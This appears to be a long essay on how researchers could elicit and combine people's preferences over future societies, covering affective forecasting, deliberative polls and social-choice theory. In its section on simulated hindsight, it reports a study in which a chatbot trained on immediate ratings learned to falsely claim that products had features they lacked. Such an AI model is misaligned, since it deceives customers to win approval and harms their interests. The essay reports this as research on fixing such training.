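Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. They found the same pattern for the poems, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's online record of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.

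If the theory is right, comparing futures in pairs biases the answers, because respondents see two societies at once while inhabitants live in only one. Suppose a survey describes two versions of society B. In one, the average income is $80,000 and most jobs are dull. In the other, it is $70,000 and most jobs are interesting. Seeing the figures side by side, Tom picks the dull jobs, because the extra $10,000 seems worth three points to him and an interesting job seems worth two. Once he lives there, he no longer has the lower figure to compare with his income, so the extra money adds only half a point, but he still has to do a dull job every day. A researcher who fits a model to such answers would give income too much weight in every future she scores.

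The bias should be weaker for features that people can judge without a comparison. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grades, students gave almost the same ratings whether they saw one grade or all of them. Working hours may be similar, since most adults know what a forty-hour week is like. People living in 2060 will also compare their lives with those of their parents and neighbours, so they won't judge them purely in single evaluation.

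Side-by-side tables matched the Swiss citizenship votes well, which is consistent with Hsee and Zhang because a format can be excellent for predicting how people vote and still predict poorly how they will feel about living with the result.

Rating each society alone is not always better, though. Suppose one group reads about a country with 1,000 road deaths a year and another reads about the same country with 3,000. Both groups may think "that's bad" and give the same rating. But the 2,000 additional deaths matter whether or not the average inhabitant notices them, and a side-by-side comparison makes them obvious. The researcher could use both methods and look for societies whose ranking differs between them. She would then have to decide whether the feature responsible matters only when people notice it, like a slightly higher income, or matters regardless, like the deaths.

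### Reports from people who have been there

People can also learn what something is like from someone who has tried it. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a short profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. TIME's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) reports that the other woman's rating reduced the prediction error by 49 percent, but 84 percent of the participants thought a photograph and profile would be more useful for their next date. In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel about an unflattering judgment of their personality. Knowing how another student had reacted reduced the error by 63 percent compared with reading descriptions of the possible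 judgments.

Only 25 women took part in the dating experiment. A National Science Foundation report on follow-up research describes a successful replication in Korea and a finding that strangers' reports were as useful as friends'. Such reports presumably work because a rating reflects everything that happened on the date, including things no profile would mention. But they also depend on people reacting alike. People's tastes in societies may differ much more than their reactions to an insult, so Maria would learn more from people with similar values than from a random stranger.

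A survey of futures would also have to include the description, which Gilbert and colleagues withheld. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) tested how people predict their happiness when they have both a description and other people's ratings. They asked British students to imagine having kidney disease and to predict their happiness a year later. Some learned that ten patients had reported an average happiness of 6.5 out of 9. Students who read only a description of the disease predicted the least happiness. Those who also saw the patients' rating made predictions closer to it. Students who saw the rating alone came closer still, but even they expected to be less happy than the patients.

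For society A, the closest substitutes for such a report would come from people who already live with part of it. People who have cut their working week from forty hours to fifteen could describe the free time, and participants in guaranteed-income trials could describe receiving money without working for it. A respondent might then read that, of 200 people who cut their hours, 130 were glad and 70 wanted to go back. But as with the job guarantee in Marienthal, most people around them still work full time, so they may feel lonelier or luckier than they would in society A.

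Migrants and people who have lived through a revolution can compare whole societies from experience. East Germans, for example, experienced both guaranteed jobs and a market economy. But they were also younger under the first system, and the dialysis patients' mistake about healthy life is another reason not to trust such comparisons completely.

A novelist or a language model could write a diary of a day in society A. The diary would look like a report, but it would be another description, containing only what its author thought of. The dater's rating, by contrast, was informative because the date had taken place.

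### Did psychologists ask the wrong question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that much of this research makes people look worse at predicting their feelings than they are. In a typical study, a researcher asks people to imagine that their candidate has lost an election and to predict how they will feel in general. After the election, the researcher asks how they feel in general, without mentioning the result. Levine and colleagues think many people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think about the loss, which would mean that their predictions and later reports describe different things.

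Researchers surveyed 394 students who had a favourite in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, some students predicted how happy they would be in general, and others predicted how happy they would be about the result. In the days after the vote, the researchers asked them about one or the other. Students who were asked both times about their feelings about the result predicted them accurately. Those who were asked both times about their feelings in general overestimated how much the result would affect them. In a further study, clarifying the general question reduced the overestimate.

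Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues' review had left out many studies that contradicted its findings, miscoded some of those it included, and combined experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they made the changes their critics wanted.

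The dispute is mainly about the size of the errors and which feelings they concern, since Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. Their criticism also seems to hardly weaken the dialysis study, in which healthy participants estimated how much of their time they would spend in each of five moods. That question is hard to mistake for one about how they would feel when thinking about their kidneys.

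A survey of futures should still separate the two questions. Maria may know that she would resent the concentrated ownership in society B whenever she thought about it, but overestimate how often she would think about it. Her resentment is a reason against society B even if it rarely affects her mood, but a researcher shouldn't record it as a prediction that she would be miserable there.

### When the future changes the judge

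In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices for which even a good imagination is not enough. Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way nothing else could, and some also change what people care about most. Having a first child may do both. Paul also imagines a person who has the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends who have become vampires all love it, and they say that no human can understand what it is like.

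Paul's argument begins with a common way of making big decisions, in which people imagine what each life would be like for them and choose the one they value most. If an experience is unlike any they have had, they can't know how much they would value it. If it would also change their values, knowing what it is like would not settle the matter, because they may judge it differently before and after. Paul concludes that people cannot rationally make such decisions in the usual way. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

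Other people's reports weaken the first part of this argument. If most parents who resemble Maria are glad to have children, she has evidence about how she would feel, even if she can't imagine it. Paul worries that a person who relies on such statistics loses touch with her own point of view. That worry may be reasonable for Maria's choice of whether to have a child, but it doesn't apply to a ministry, which has no inner life. Curiosity is also a poor reason to choose a society that other people will have to live in.

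The second part of the argument is harder to answer. The vampires' enthusiasm shows that they like being vampires, but a human who hates the thought of drinking blood can accept this and still refuse to become one. People who will be younger than about 34 in 2060 have not been born yet, and they will grow up in whichever society their elders build. They may well approve of that society by standards it taught them.

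The political theorist Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that, like the fox's, adjust to what is available. In society A, where few people start businesses, someone who would have loved to run one may never form the wish. Her contentment then isn't evidence that a society with few businesses suits her, because it shows only that she has adjusted.

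Elster thinks some changes of taste are unlike the fox's, because people can also learn from experience or deliberately train themselves to want different things. One way to tell the difference is to restore the missing option. If the woman in society A gets the chance to start a business and immediately wants to, her earlier contentment was probably resignation. If she has tried both lives and still prefers her short working week, she has probably learned from experience.

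In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum discusses Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India. She earned less than the men and had no prospect of promotion, but did not complain, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction cannot be the measure of a just society. She proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and taking part in politics.

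But the same reasoning could be used to dismiss the good mood of dialysis patients as sour grapes. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction this way because doing so assumes that their lives are bad. Satisfaction alone can't show whether Jayamma and the patients are alike. We also need to know whether people were aware of alternatives, whether they could leave and whether anyone punished complaints. A description of a future can include these facts. In Conn's summary of "Benevolent Dictator", most inhabitants approve of the AI's strict rules. Their approval would be much stronger evidence for the rules if they had been free to live elsewhere, and very weak evidence if the AI had brought them up to approve.

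### Should lived satisfaction be the standard?

The people who live in a future will suffer its harms, so their experience seems a better standard than the guesses of people who read a paragraph about it. The students who chose a failure and a large chocolate for others were told to make those people happy. They made a mistake by their own standard, and information about how the others felt could have corrected it.

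But people often want more than happiness, as most people's refusal of Nozick's experience machine suggests. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested this in a 2012 paper, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* They gave about 2,700 Americans choices such as a job that pays $80,000 and leaves enough time for sleep or one that pays $140,000 but allows only six hours a night. Respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers matched about 83 percent of the time. When they differed, it was often because people chose more money over the option they thought would make them happier. Their choices also depended on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness.

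Errors in predicting happiness cannot explain these mismatches, because the researchers compared each choice with the respondent's own prediction. Some people may still have chosen badly, for example out of habit. But a father who takes a tiring job to pay for his daughter's education may know exactly what he is giving up.

Even when 83 percent of people choose the society they expect to be happier in, the winner could depend on which question the researcher asks. In a survey of 3,000 people, the other 510 choose one society and expect to be happier in the other. In the original example, 1,800 people chose society A. If all 510 were among them, only 1,290 people would expect to be happier in A, and 1,710 would expect to be happier in B.

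*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) concludes that public policy has to draw on both people's choices and their experience. One way to do this is to look at the reason for each choice. Some participants in the Global Dialogue opposed a guaranteed income because they predicted it would cause boredom and drinking. If a trial finds neither, that counts against their choice. Someone else may oppose it because she thinks healthy adults owe their neighbours some work, and evidence that recipients are happy would not prove her wrong.

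### Judging after simulated consequences

AI researchers have tried to get judgments based on experience without making people wait for that experience. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that people usually give this feedback before they know how the advice worked out. Their ratings therefore depend on what they expect to happen, and training rewards the chatbot for making those expectations too optimistic.

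In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a second model simulates the outcome, and an evaluator gives feedback only after that. In the main tests, the chatbot advised customers on products such as televisions. It could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the feature she needed got −1. One who bought a suitable product got the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

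A language model played the customers and evaluators during training. With immediate feedback, the chatbot's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' actual utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Before they learned this, people rated the dishonest chatbot, which was trained on immediate feedback, about the same as the honest one, which was trained on hindsight (3.74 and 3.69). Afterward, the dishonest chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the honest one's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64 percent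 for the dishonest chatbot and 23 percent for the honest one.

A survey of futures could use the same idea. After Maria chose society A, a simulator would show her random days in the lives of twenty inhabitants, and then she would choose again. This would help protect her from choosing a society because its description raised false hopes, as long as the description's writer had no influence on the simulator.

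Liang and colleagues found that the simulator doesn't have to be very good. When they replaced it with a much smaller model, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12. But whether a television has the required resolution is a matter of fact, and the researchers had a table with the right answer. No such table exists for society A. If a simulator wrongly portrays people with free time as lonely, it will do so in every simulated life, and showing Maria more of these lives will make her more confident of the mistake.

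The customers' needs also stayed the same. Simulated hindsight can correct Maria's picture of society A, but she still judges it as the person she is now. The simulator could model an older Maria who approves of A, but this would bring back the vampire problem.

The mathematical argument for the method also assumes that later consequences count for less. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, ignoring everything after step N changes the comparison of two outcomes by at most

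γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible value of a single step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the possible error is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. But if people in 2160 count as much as people in 2060, γ equals 1 and the formula gives no limit at all. A simulation that stops in 2060 could then miss the consequences that matter most.

A researcher who wants to use simulated lives should run several simulators with different assumptions, for instance about what people do with their free time. Suppose people in society A work fifteen hours a week, and respondents prefer it to the alternative when the simulator assumes its inhabitants join choirs, but not when it assumes they drink alone. The researcher would learn more from studying how people who already work fifteen hours a week spend their free time than from surveying another thousand respondents.

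## Deliberative polls and considered preferences

A respondent choosing between societies A and B could learn a lot from people who already work fifteen hours a week, but only if someone tells her about them and she takes the time to think. An ordinary survey gives her a few minutes, and she has little reason to do her own research because her answer is one of thousands and will hardly affect the result. Supporters of deliberative polling want to correct ignorance and carelessness by informing people, letting them argue with one another, and then asking again.

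They hope that the second answers will reflect informed, considered preferences. There is always another fact to learn, so a preference can only be more or less considered. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, define the ideal end point as the attitude a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which they call her full-consideration attitude. If A is Maria's present attitude toward licensing machines, on a scale from 0 to 1, and A* is her full-consideration attitude, they measure how appropriate her present attitude is for her as

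1 − |A − A*|

If she supports licensing at 0.8 but would support it at only 0.5 after considering everything, the result is 0.7. Deliberation should bring that result closer to 1. But nobody can observe A*, as Luskin and colleagues acknowledge, so the evidence that deliberation does this has to be indirect.

### A weekend on electricity

Eight electric utilities held deliberative polls in and around Texas between 1996 and 1998. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, explain that these companies were regulated monopolies and had to take customers' preferences into account when planning how to meet future demand. But most customers had no developed opinion about power plants. The companies learned little from focus groups, and town-hall meetings mainly attracted people with a lot at stake.

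In each poll, interviewers first gave a questionnaire by telephone to a random sample of about 800 to 1,500 people. They then invited these people to a deliberative event lasting up to a weekend, and offered $150 to $200 for attending and finishing a second questionnaire. About 200 came to each event. Beforehand, they received briefing materials with the main arguments for and against each way of meeting demand. A committee that included consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users had to agree that the materials were fair.

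At the event, the organisers divided participants at random into groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator. The groups discussed the options and prepared questions, which they put to panels of experts with opposing views. The groups did not have to reach agreement. At the end, each participant answered the original questions again.

Opinions might have changed over the same period without deliberation, for example because of a power cut. Some organisers therefore also survey a control group of people who don't attend. If support for a policy rises by 15 points among participants and by 5 in the control group, the event probably accounts for about 10 points of the rise. The Texas polls had no control groups, but Luskin and colleagues point out that there was no major news about electricity at the time.

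*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that in Corpus Christi, the share of participants who wanted the utility to pursue renewable energy first fell from 67 to 16 percent after deliberation. Energy efficiency became the most popular first choice, at 46 percent. Lehr and colleagues think participants had realised that wind and solar power could not yet meet all demand, and that using less electricity was cheap and easy. But across the eight polls, the share willing to pay something extra for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent.

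These results are compatible. A person can want her electric utility to start with efficiency and still pay two dollars a month for wind power. In Corpus Christi, 54 percent of participants ranked renewables first or second. But a planner who looked only at first choices would have concluded that deliberation had turned the public against wind.

Lehr and colleagues also found that people's values, such as the importance of having enough electricity, generally changed less than their choices between energy sources. In terms of the earlier formula, deliberation seems to have mainly changed P(w | d), what people expected from each option, rather than u(w), how much they liked the outcomes. This is what we would hope for if ignorance was the problem. However, participants in some of the polls did come to care much less about having the cheapest electricity.

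The utilities began to build these preferences into their plans. The company in Corpus Christi proposed charging every customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a new wind farm. When others challenged the plan, the company cited a survey taken more than a year after the event, in which participants found the charge acceptable. In 1999, Texas passed a law requiring electricity sellers to get about 3 percent of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003, companies had added more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity.

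It is less clear how much of this the polls caused. *What Texans want from their electric utility*, a conference paper from the time, attributes nearly $200 million of new projects mainly to the utilities recognizing what customers wanted. Pat Wood, who chaired the state's utility commission, later said he had been no "Mr. Tree Hugger" but that travelling the state and studying surveys had convinced him of the demand for renewable energy. Lehr and colleagues give the polls only part of the credit, because Texas also had good wind sites and the technology was improving. Two of them had helped stage the polls, so they had no obvious motive to play down the polls' influence.

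### Deliberating about AI

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States deliberated online about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies helped Stanford organise the forum. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that ask about a user's culture to agents that infer it from location or language. Both accounts summarise the opinions in words and do not report how many people changed their minds.

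Meta and the Stanford lab held a separate forum on AI glasses that month. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that among 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55 to 73 percent, while support fell from 18 to 16 percent. Most of the rise in opposition was matched by a fall in the share of people who were in the middle or had no opinion, so deliberation seems to have given people opinions more often than it reversed them.

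The same participants also considered a future ten years away in which people commonly wear AI glasses. After deliberation, 83 percent wanted to control what their own glasses recorded in that future, compared with 86 percent when asked about the present. Perhaps people want this control whatever the future is like, or they may not have imagined a very different world because they were told only that the glasses would be common.

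In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national deliberation on a Colorado law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. These are small samples for measuring opinion. If about half of each group supported a proposal, the final answers of the Colorado participants and their control group would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points before we could rule out chance with much confidence. The national groups would have to differ by about 9 points.

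A few months later, a working group that Colorado's governor had convened agreed on a plan to replace the law's rules, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Opinions about particular rules can quickly lose their relevance. Preferences about what kind of society to live in might be useful for longer, but deliberative polls have mostly asked about policies and products.

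Organisers of a deliberative poll on societies A and B would first have to settle what the descriptions don't specify, such as wages and the right to emigrate. Otherwise the groups might discuss different societies.

Finding experts would be harder. The panellists in Texas could say what a wind farm costs, but nobody knows whether people in society A will be lonely. The organisers could invite people who have cut their working hours, along with economists who disagree about the effects. Participants would then learn how uncertain the forecasts are, which would be useful even if it left many of them undecided.

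Participants would also have time for very few comparisons in a weekend. A researcher could use an ordinary survey to find the two or three futures people most prefer and a deliberative poll to compare them. But if people reject a future in the ordinary survey because they misunderstand it, that future never reaches the deliberative poll.

### Is the second answer better?

*DeliberationBench (2026)* uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users' opinions. This makes sense only if deliberation tends to improve opinions. Participants learn a lot. In Texas, the share of factual questions they answered correctly rose by 22 percentage points on average, although in Shreveport the share who knew which group of customers uses the most electricity fell from 53 to 40 percent. But people's opinions can also move in opposite directions after they read different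 true facts, as the experiment with texts about AI and the environment showed.

Opinions might also change for reasons that have little to do with the formal discussions. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested this in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002 (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). The 133 participants discussed two issues, the future of the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Half the groups discussed the airport first, and the rest started with revenue sharing. Everyone answered the questionnaire before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

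By the middle of the weekend, people who had discussed revenue-sharing had moved 0.31 toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who had discussed the airport had hardly moved on revenue-sharing, but they shifted by 0.32 once they discussed it too. Since the order of topics was random, the sessions almost certainly caused most of the change. Opinions on the airport changed less, and the difference between the two halves could have been chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people already knew more about the airport, which the main local newspaper had covered in 74 articles over the previous year, compared with seven on revenue-sharing.

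Few people have thought much about society A, so deliberation would probably have a large effect there too. However, the sessions could change opinions without improving them, as a persuasive lie would. Defenders can point out that learning followed the same pattern. By the middle of the weekend, knowledge of revenue-sharing had risen by 40 points among those who had discussed it, and by 6 among the others. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the small groups from that of the expert panels.

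Critics of group discussion worry that people give in to social pressure. Luskin and Sood's paper examines three possible results: homogenization, where members' opinions become more alike; polarization, where a group's average opinion moves toward the nearer extreme; and domination, where the average moves toward the initial opinion of the group's men or its richer or better-educated members. The paper covers 2,601 group-issue pairs from 372 groups in 21 deliberative polls.

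Opinions became more alike in 60 percent of these cases, but the average change was smaller than if two people in a group of twenty had each moved a tenth of the scale toward the average. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in only 45 percent of cases, and toward the opinion of their more advantaged members in slightly under half. The average participant's answers moved by a fifth of the scale, so these results weren't due to people refusing to change their minds.

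These results count against the claim that discussion regularly distorts opinions in one of these ways. They don't rule out that individual groups went wrong in opposite directions, or that one influence pushed all the groups the same way. Luskin and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the design of deliberative polls, which don't ask groups for a joint decision, discourage shows of hands and collect final answers anonymously. Juries and assemblies that have to agree on recommendations may put more pressure on their members.

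The people who attend may also be unrepresentative. In Texas, only about 8 percent of the people interviewers tried to reach both answered the first questionnaire and attended. Attendees' initial answers differed significantly from those of other interviewees on 6 percent of policy questions, about what chance alone would produce. Attendees might still respond differently to arguments, which the first questionnaire can't measure.

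Even a perfectly representative group stops representing current opinion once it has deliberated. The answers people give before deliberating are better evidence for a politician who wants to win next month's election, because most voters won't spend a weekend on the subject. Fishkin defends the answers given afterward as showing what the public would think under good conditions. That seems closer to what we want to know when choosing an objective that will guide a society for decades.

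### Who writes the briefing

In 2003, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether conversation can weaken the influence of a one-sided article. Participants read one of two articles about a campaign finance law, one emphasising free speech and the other the power of special interests. The emphasis affected their opinions. This effect persisted when they talked only with people who had read the same article, but disappeared when they talked with people who had read the other one.

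A deliberative poll mixes people with different opinions, which should reduce framing effects, but they all read the same briefing. If the briefing presents ownership in society B only as a source of inequality, every group resembles Druckman and Nelson's groups of people who had read the same article. Participants may already know the other side of the argument when the subject is a familiar law, but they are less likely to know it when the subject is an invented society.

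What a briefing leaves out can also matter. In the first three Texas polls, participants became less favourable to competition between electricity companies, although the briefing and the discussions had barely touched on it. The later polls covered it directly, and support rose in some and fell in others, though most of the changes could have been chance. So people may change their answer to a question over the weekend without having considered it.

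Defenders reply that no single interest controls a good briefing. The committees in Texas included natural opponents, and 231 experts appeared at the eight events, most of them only once. The results were similar across events, so a few charismatic speakers probably didn't produce them. All the events could still have shared a bias, but rival experts give participants a chance to hear what the briefing omits.

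Outsiders, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society organisation, also vetted the briefing for the forum on AI agents. Still, a sponsor can influence a poll by choosing its subject. Meta sells AI glasses, and participants in its forum considered who should decide how people use them in public. Four of the five proposals gave the decision to individuals, companies, governments or the AI assistant, and the fifth called for no rules. None proposed a ban, although a government with the power to decide could impose one.

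Meta and Stanford held forums with people from nine countries between 2023 and 2025 and asked them whether AI has a positive effect on their lives. In all ten national samples, the share who thought so rose by 1 to 12 percentage points during the event. People may have learned about benefits they had overlooked. They may also have viewed AI more favourably because an AI company had invited them, or because they had enjoyed the discussion. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by comparing participants with a control group that stays at home.

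Organisers could test whether the result depends on who wrote the briefing by having rival committees each write one and randomly assigning each participant to read one of the two. If society A wins in both groups, its lead doesn't depend on which committee wrote the briefing. If each committee's favourite wins among the people who read its briefing, the researcher has measured the committees' influence and should leave the two societies unranked.

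### Moderation and summaries by machine

A traditional deliberative poll costs too much for more than a few hundred people to take part. Stanford's online platform reduces the cost by replacing human moderators with software that manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet participants to talk, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation (2026)* says that the platform hosted dozens of deliberations between 2018 and 2025. Participants in the forum on AI glasses could also question a chatbot, and 57 percent did. The chatbot drew only on the briefing materials, so it could explain them but couldn't supply information the committee had left out.

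In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI could extend deliberation to many thousands of people. A language model could ask each person to reflect on their first reaction, summarise everyone's contributions and keep the discussion civil. Adding another participant would cost little. They want AI to support people's judgment without reaching conclusions for them.

Summarising is the riskiest of these tasks because it means deciding what to leave out. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views, as does the text the models learn from. Suppose 10,000 people discuss society A, and 300 of them, mostly disabled people, ask who will look after them when most carers work fifteen hours a week. If the summary keeps only the most common points, the other 9,700 may never consider the question. The 300 can still vote in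 the final questionnaire, but they have lost the chance to persuade the others. If organisers use the summary as the result instead of the questionnaire, the 300 lose their votes too.

Organisers can check for such omissions by showing participants the summary and asking whether it includes their main concern. They should compare the answers of different groups, because overall satisfaction could be 97 percent even if all 300 found their concern missing. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out that people who use AI to scale up collective decisions have paid much less attention to whether the losing side accepts the outcome as fair. Someone who never heard her objection discussed has less reason to accept the outcome.

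A cheaper option would be to simulate the participants as well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation (2026)* tested this against a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 AI agents from real participants' first survey responses, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The agents did not reproduce the real participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Agents that debated did not consistently come closer to the real results than agents that produced their arguments alone.

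## Combining many people's rankings into one objective

Suppose a deliberative poll works perfectly, and everyone leaves it with a considered ranking of three societies. A has equal shares, and B has full-time jobs and concentrated ownership. C, a new option, bans most of the machines, so people keep the jobs they have today and earn less. One third of the participants want the machines' output and want to share it equally, so they rank the societies A, B, C. Another third care most about full-time work and rank them B, C, A. The last third dislike the machines but dislike concentrated ownership even more, so they rank them C, A, B.

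The first and last groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Every participant has a consistent ranking, but whichever society a government picks, there is another that two-thirds of the people would prefer.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) points out that when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the result of successive votes can depend on their order. If a ministry starts with A against B and puts the winner up against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. A Bradley–Terry model would hide this cycle. Each society wins half of its comparisons overall, so the model would give all three the same score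 and predict an even split for every pair, although every pair splits two to one.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't fully escape this kind of trouble. His theorem covers any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more futures into one combined ranking, which must be complete and transitive. He asked for four more things:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
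2. If everyone prefers one future to another, the combined ranking puts it higher.
3. The order of two futures in the combined ranking depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
4. No single person always gets their way regardless of what everyone else wants.

No rule meets all of these conditions, so each of the usual ways of combining preferences gives something up.

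| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Transitivity, because of cycles |
| Points for each place in a ranking | Independence from third options |
| Ranking one future above another only if everyone agrees | Completeness |
| Assuming that people's rankings follow a pattern | Working for every combination of rankings |
| Letting one person decide | The ban on dictators |
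| Measuring how strongly people prefer each future | The restriction to rankings |

The best-known points system is the Borda count. With three futures, each person's favourite gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer society A to society B. The researcher then adds society D, which is the same as B but slightly poorer. The 60 percent rank the three A, B, D, and the other 40 percent rank them B, D, A. A averages 1.2 points per person, B 1.4 and D 0.4. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

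Another approach is to choose by lottery instead of producing a ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which give each option a probability such that no other lottery would beat this one by majority on average. In the cycle, each society gets a one-third chance. If one society beats all the others, it gets all the probability. The draw treats the three groups fairly, but whichever society is drawn, two-thirds of the people will prefer one of the others to it.

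### Rankings that fit on a line

Cycles can't occur if people's rankings have enough in common. Suppose a state is choosing how much of the machines' output to share out equally: none, half or all. Preferences are single-peaked if we can order the options from left to right so that everyone has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. Someone whose favourite is "none" must then prefer "half" to "all", while someone whose favourite is "half" may put either extreme second.

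This rules out cycles because, when people are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. If her favourite is "half", she and everyone to her left prefer it to "all", and she and everyone to her right prefer it to "none". Each group is a majority. Removing her favourite and repeating the argument with the remaining options gives a complete ranking without a cycle. The rankings of societies A, B and C don't fit this pattern in any order, because nobody could put the middle option last, but each of the three societies comes last for a third of the people.

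List and colleagues tested whether deliberation brings people's rankings closer to a single line. They used nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, in which participants ranked three to five options per issue. For each issue, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line. On average, this share rose from 51 percent before deliberation to 61 percent afterward. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention, but hardly changed on the three prominent ones (the New Haven airport, the British monarchy and Australia's head of state).

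The largest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was on sharing tax revenue in New Haven, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share rose 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and 5 points among the rest, so learning probably contributed. People's first choices became more spread out on nine of the thirteen issues, even as more people came to see the options in the same order.

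This is good evidence that deliberation can organise a disagreement without ending it, but weaker evidence that deliberation prevents cycles, because on every issue one option already beat all the others before anyone had deliberated. Deliberation changed which option won on eight of the thirteen issues, so for a researcher who wants a societal objective, whether people had deliberated mattered more than whether their rankings could have formed a cycle.

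Whole societies are also harder to place along a single line than tax arrangements are. Two of the Texas polls asked people to rank five goals for electricity supply, such as low cost and a clean environment. Even after deliberation, only about a third of the participants gave rankings that fit a single line. Societies A, B and C differ in hours, incomes, ownership and technology, and a person who thinks mainly about ownership will order them differently from one who thinks mainly about work.

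Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that agreeing on one dimension is very demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. Everyone has to see the choice in the same terms and place the options in the same order along that dimension. If most participants come to see the three societies as a question of ownership, someone whose main concern is meaningful work has to set that concern aside or remain an exception. A single dimension is attractive when it reflects how people already think about an issue, but a moderator who pushed people toward one would remove reasons from the discussion.

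Deliberation might even create cycles. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated groups whose members exchange opinions and revise their own. When members were strongly biased toward their own opinions, deliberation tended to make the group's preferences irrational. Participants in real deliberative polls do change their answers, but they mostly discuss policies. People may be less willing to change their views about work, family or equality, which a choice between societies would involve.

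### Weak majorities and strong minorities

A majority vote between only two societies can't produce a cycle, but it can still choose the one that is much worse on average. Suppose 60 percent of people would gain 1 unit of well-being from society A and nothing from society B, and the other 40 percent would gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. The majority chooses A, even though the average gain is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units from A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 units from B.

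In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up utilities, which would favour B. In one, a person chooses between the societies without knowing who she will be, and she has an equal chance of being anyone. If she judges gambles by their average utility, she will choose B, because its average is 4 and the other society's is 0.6.

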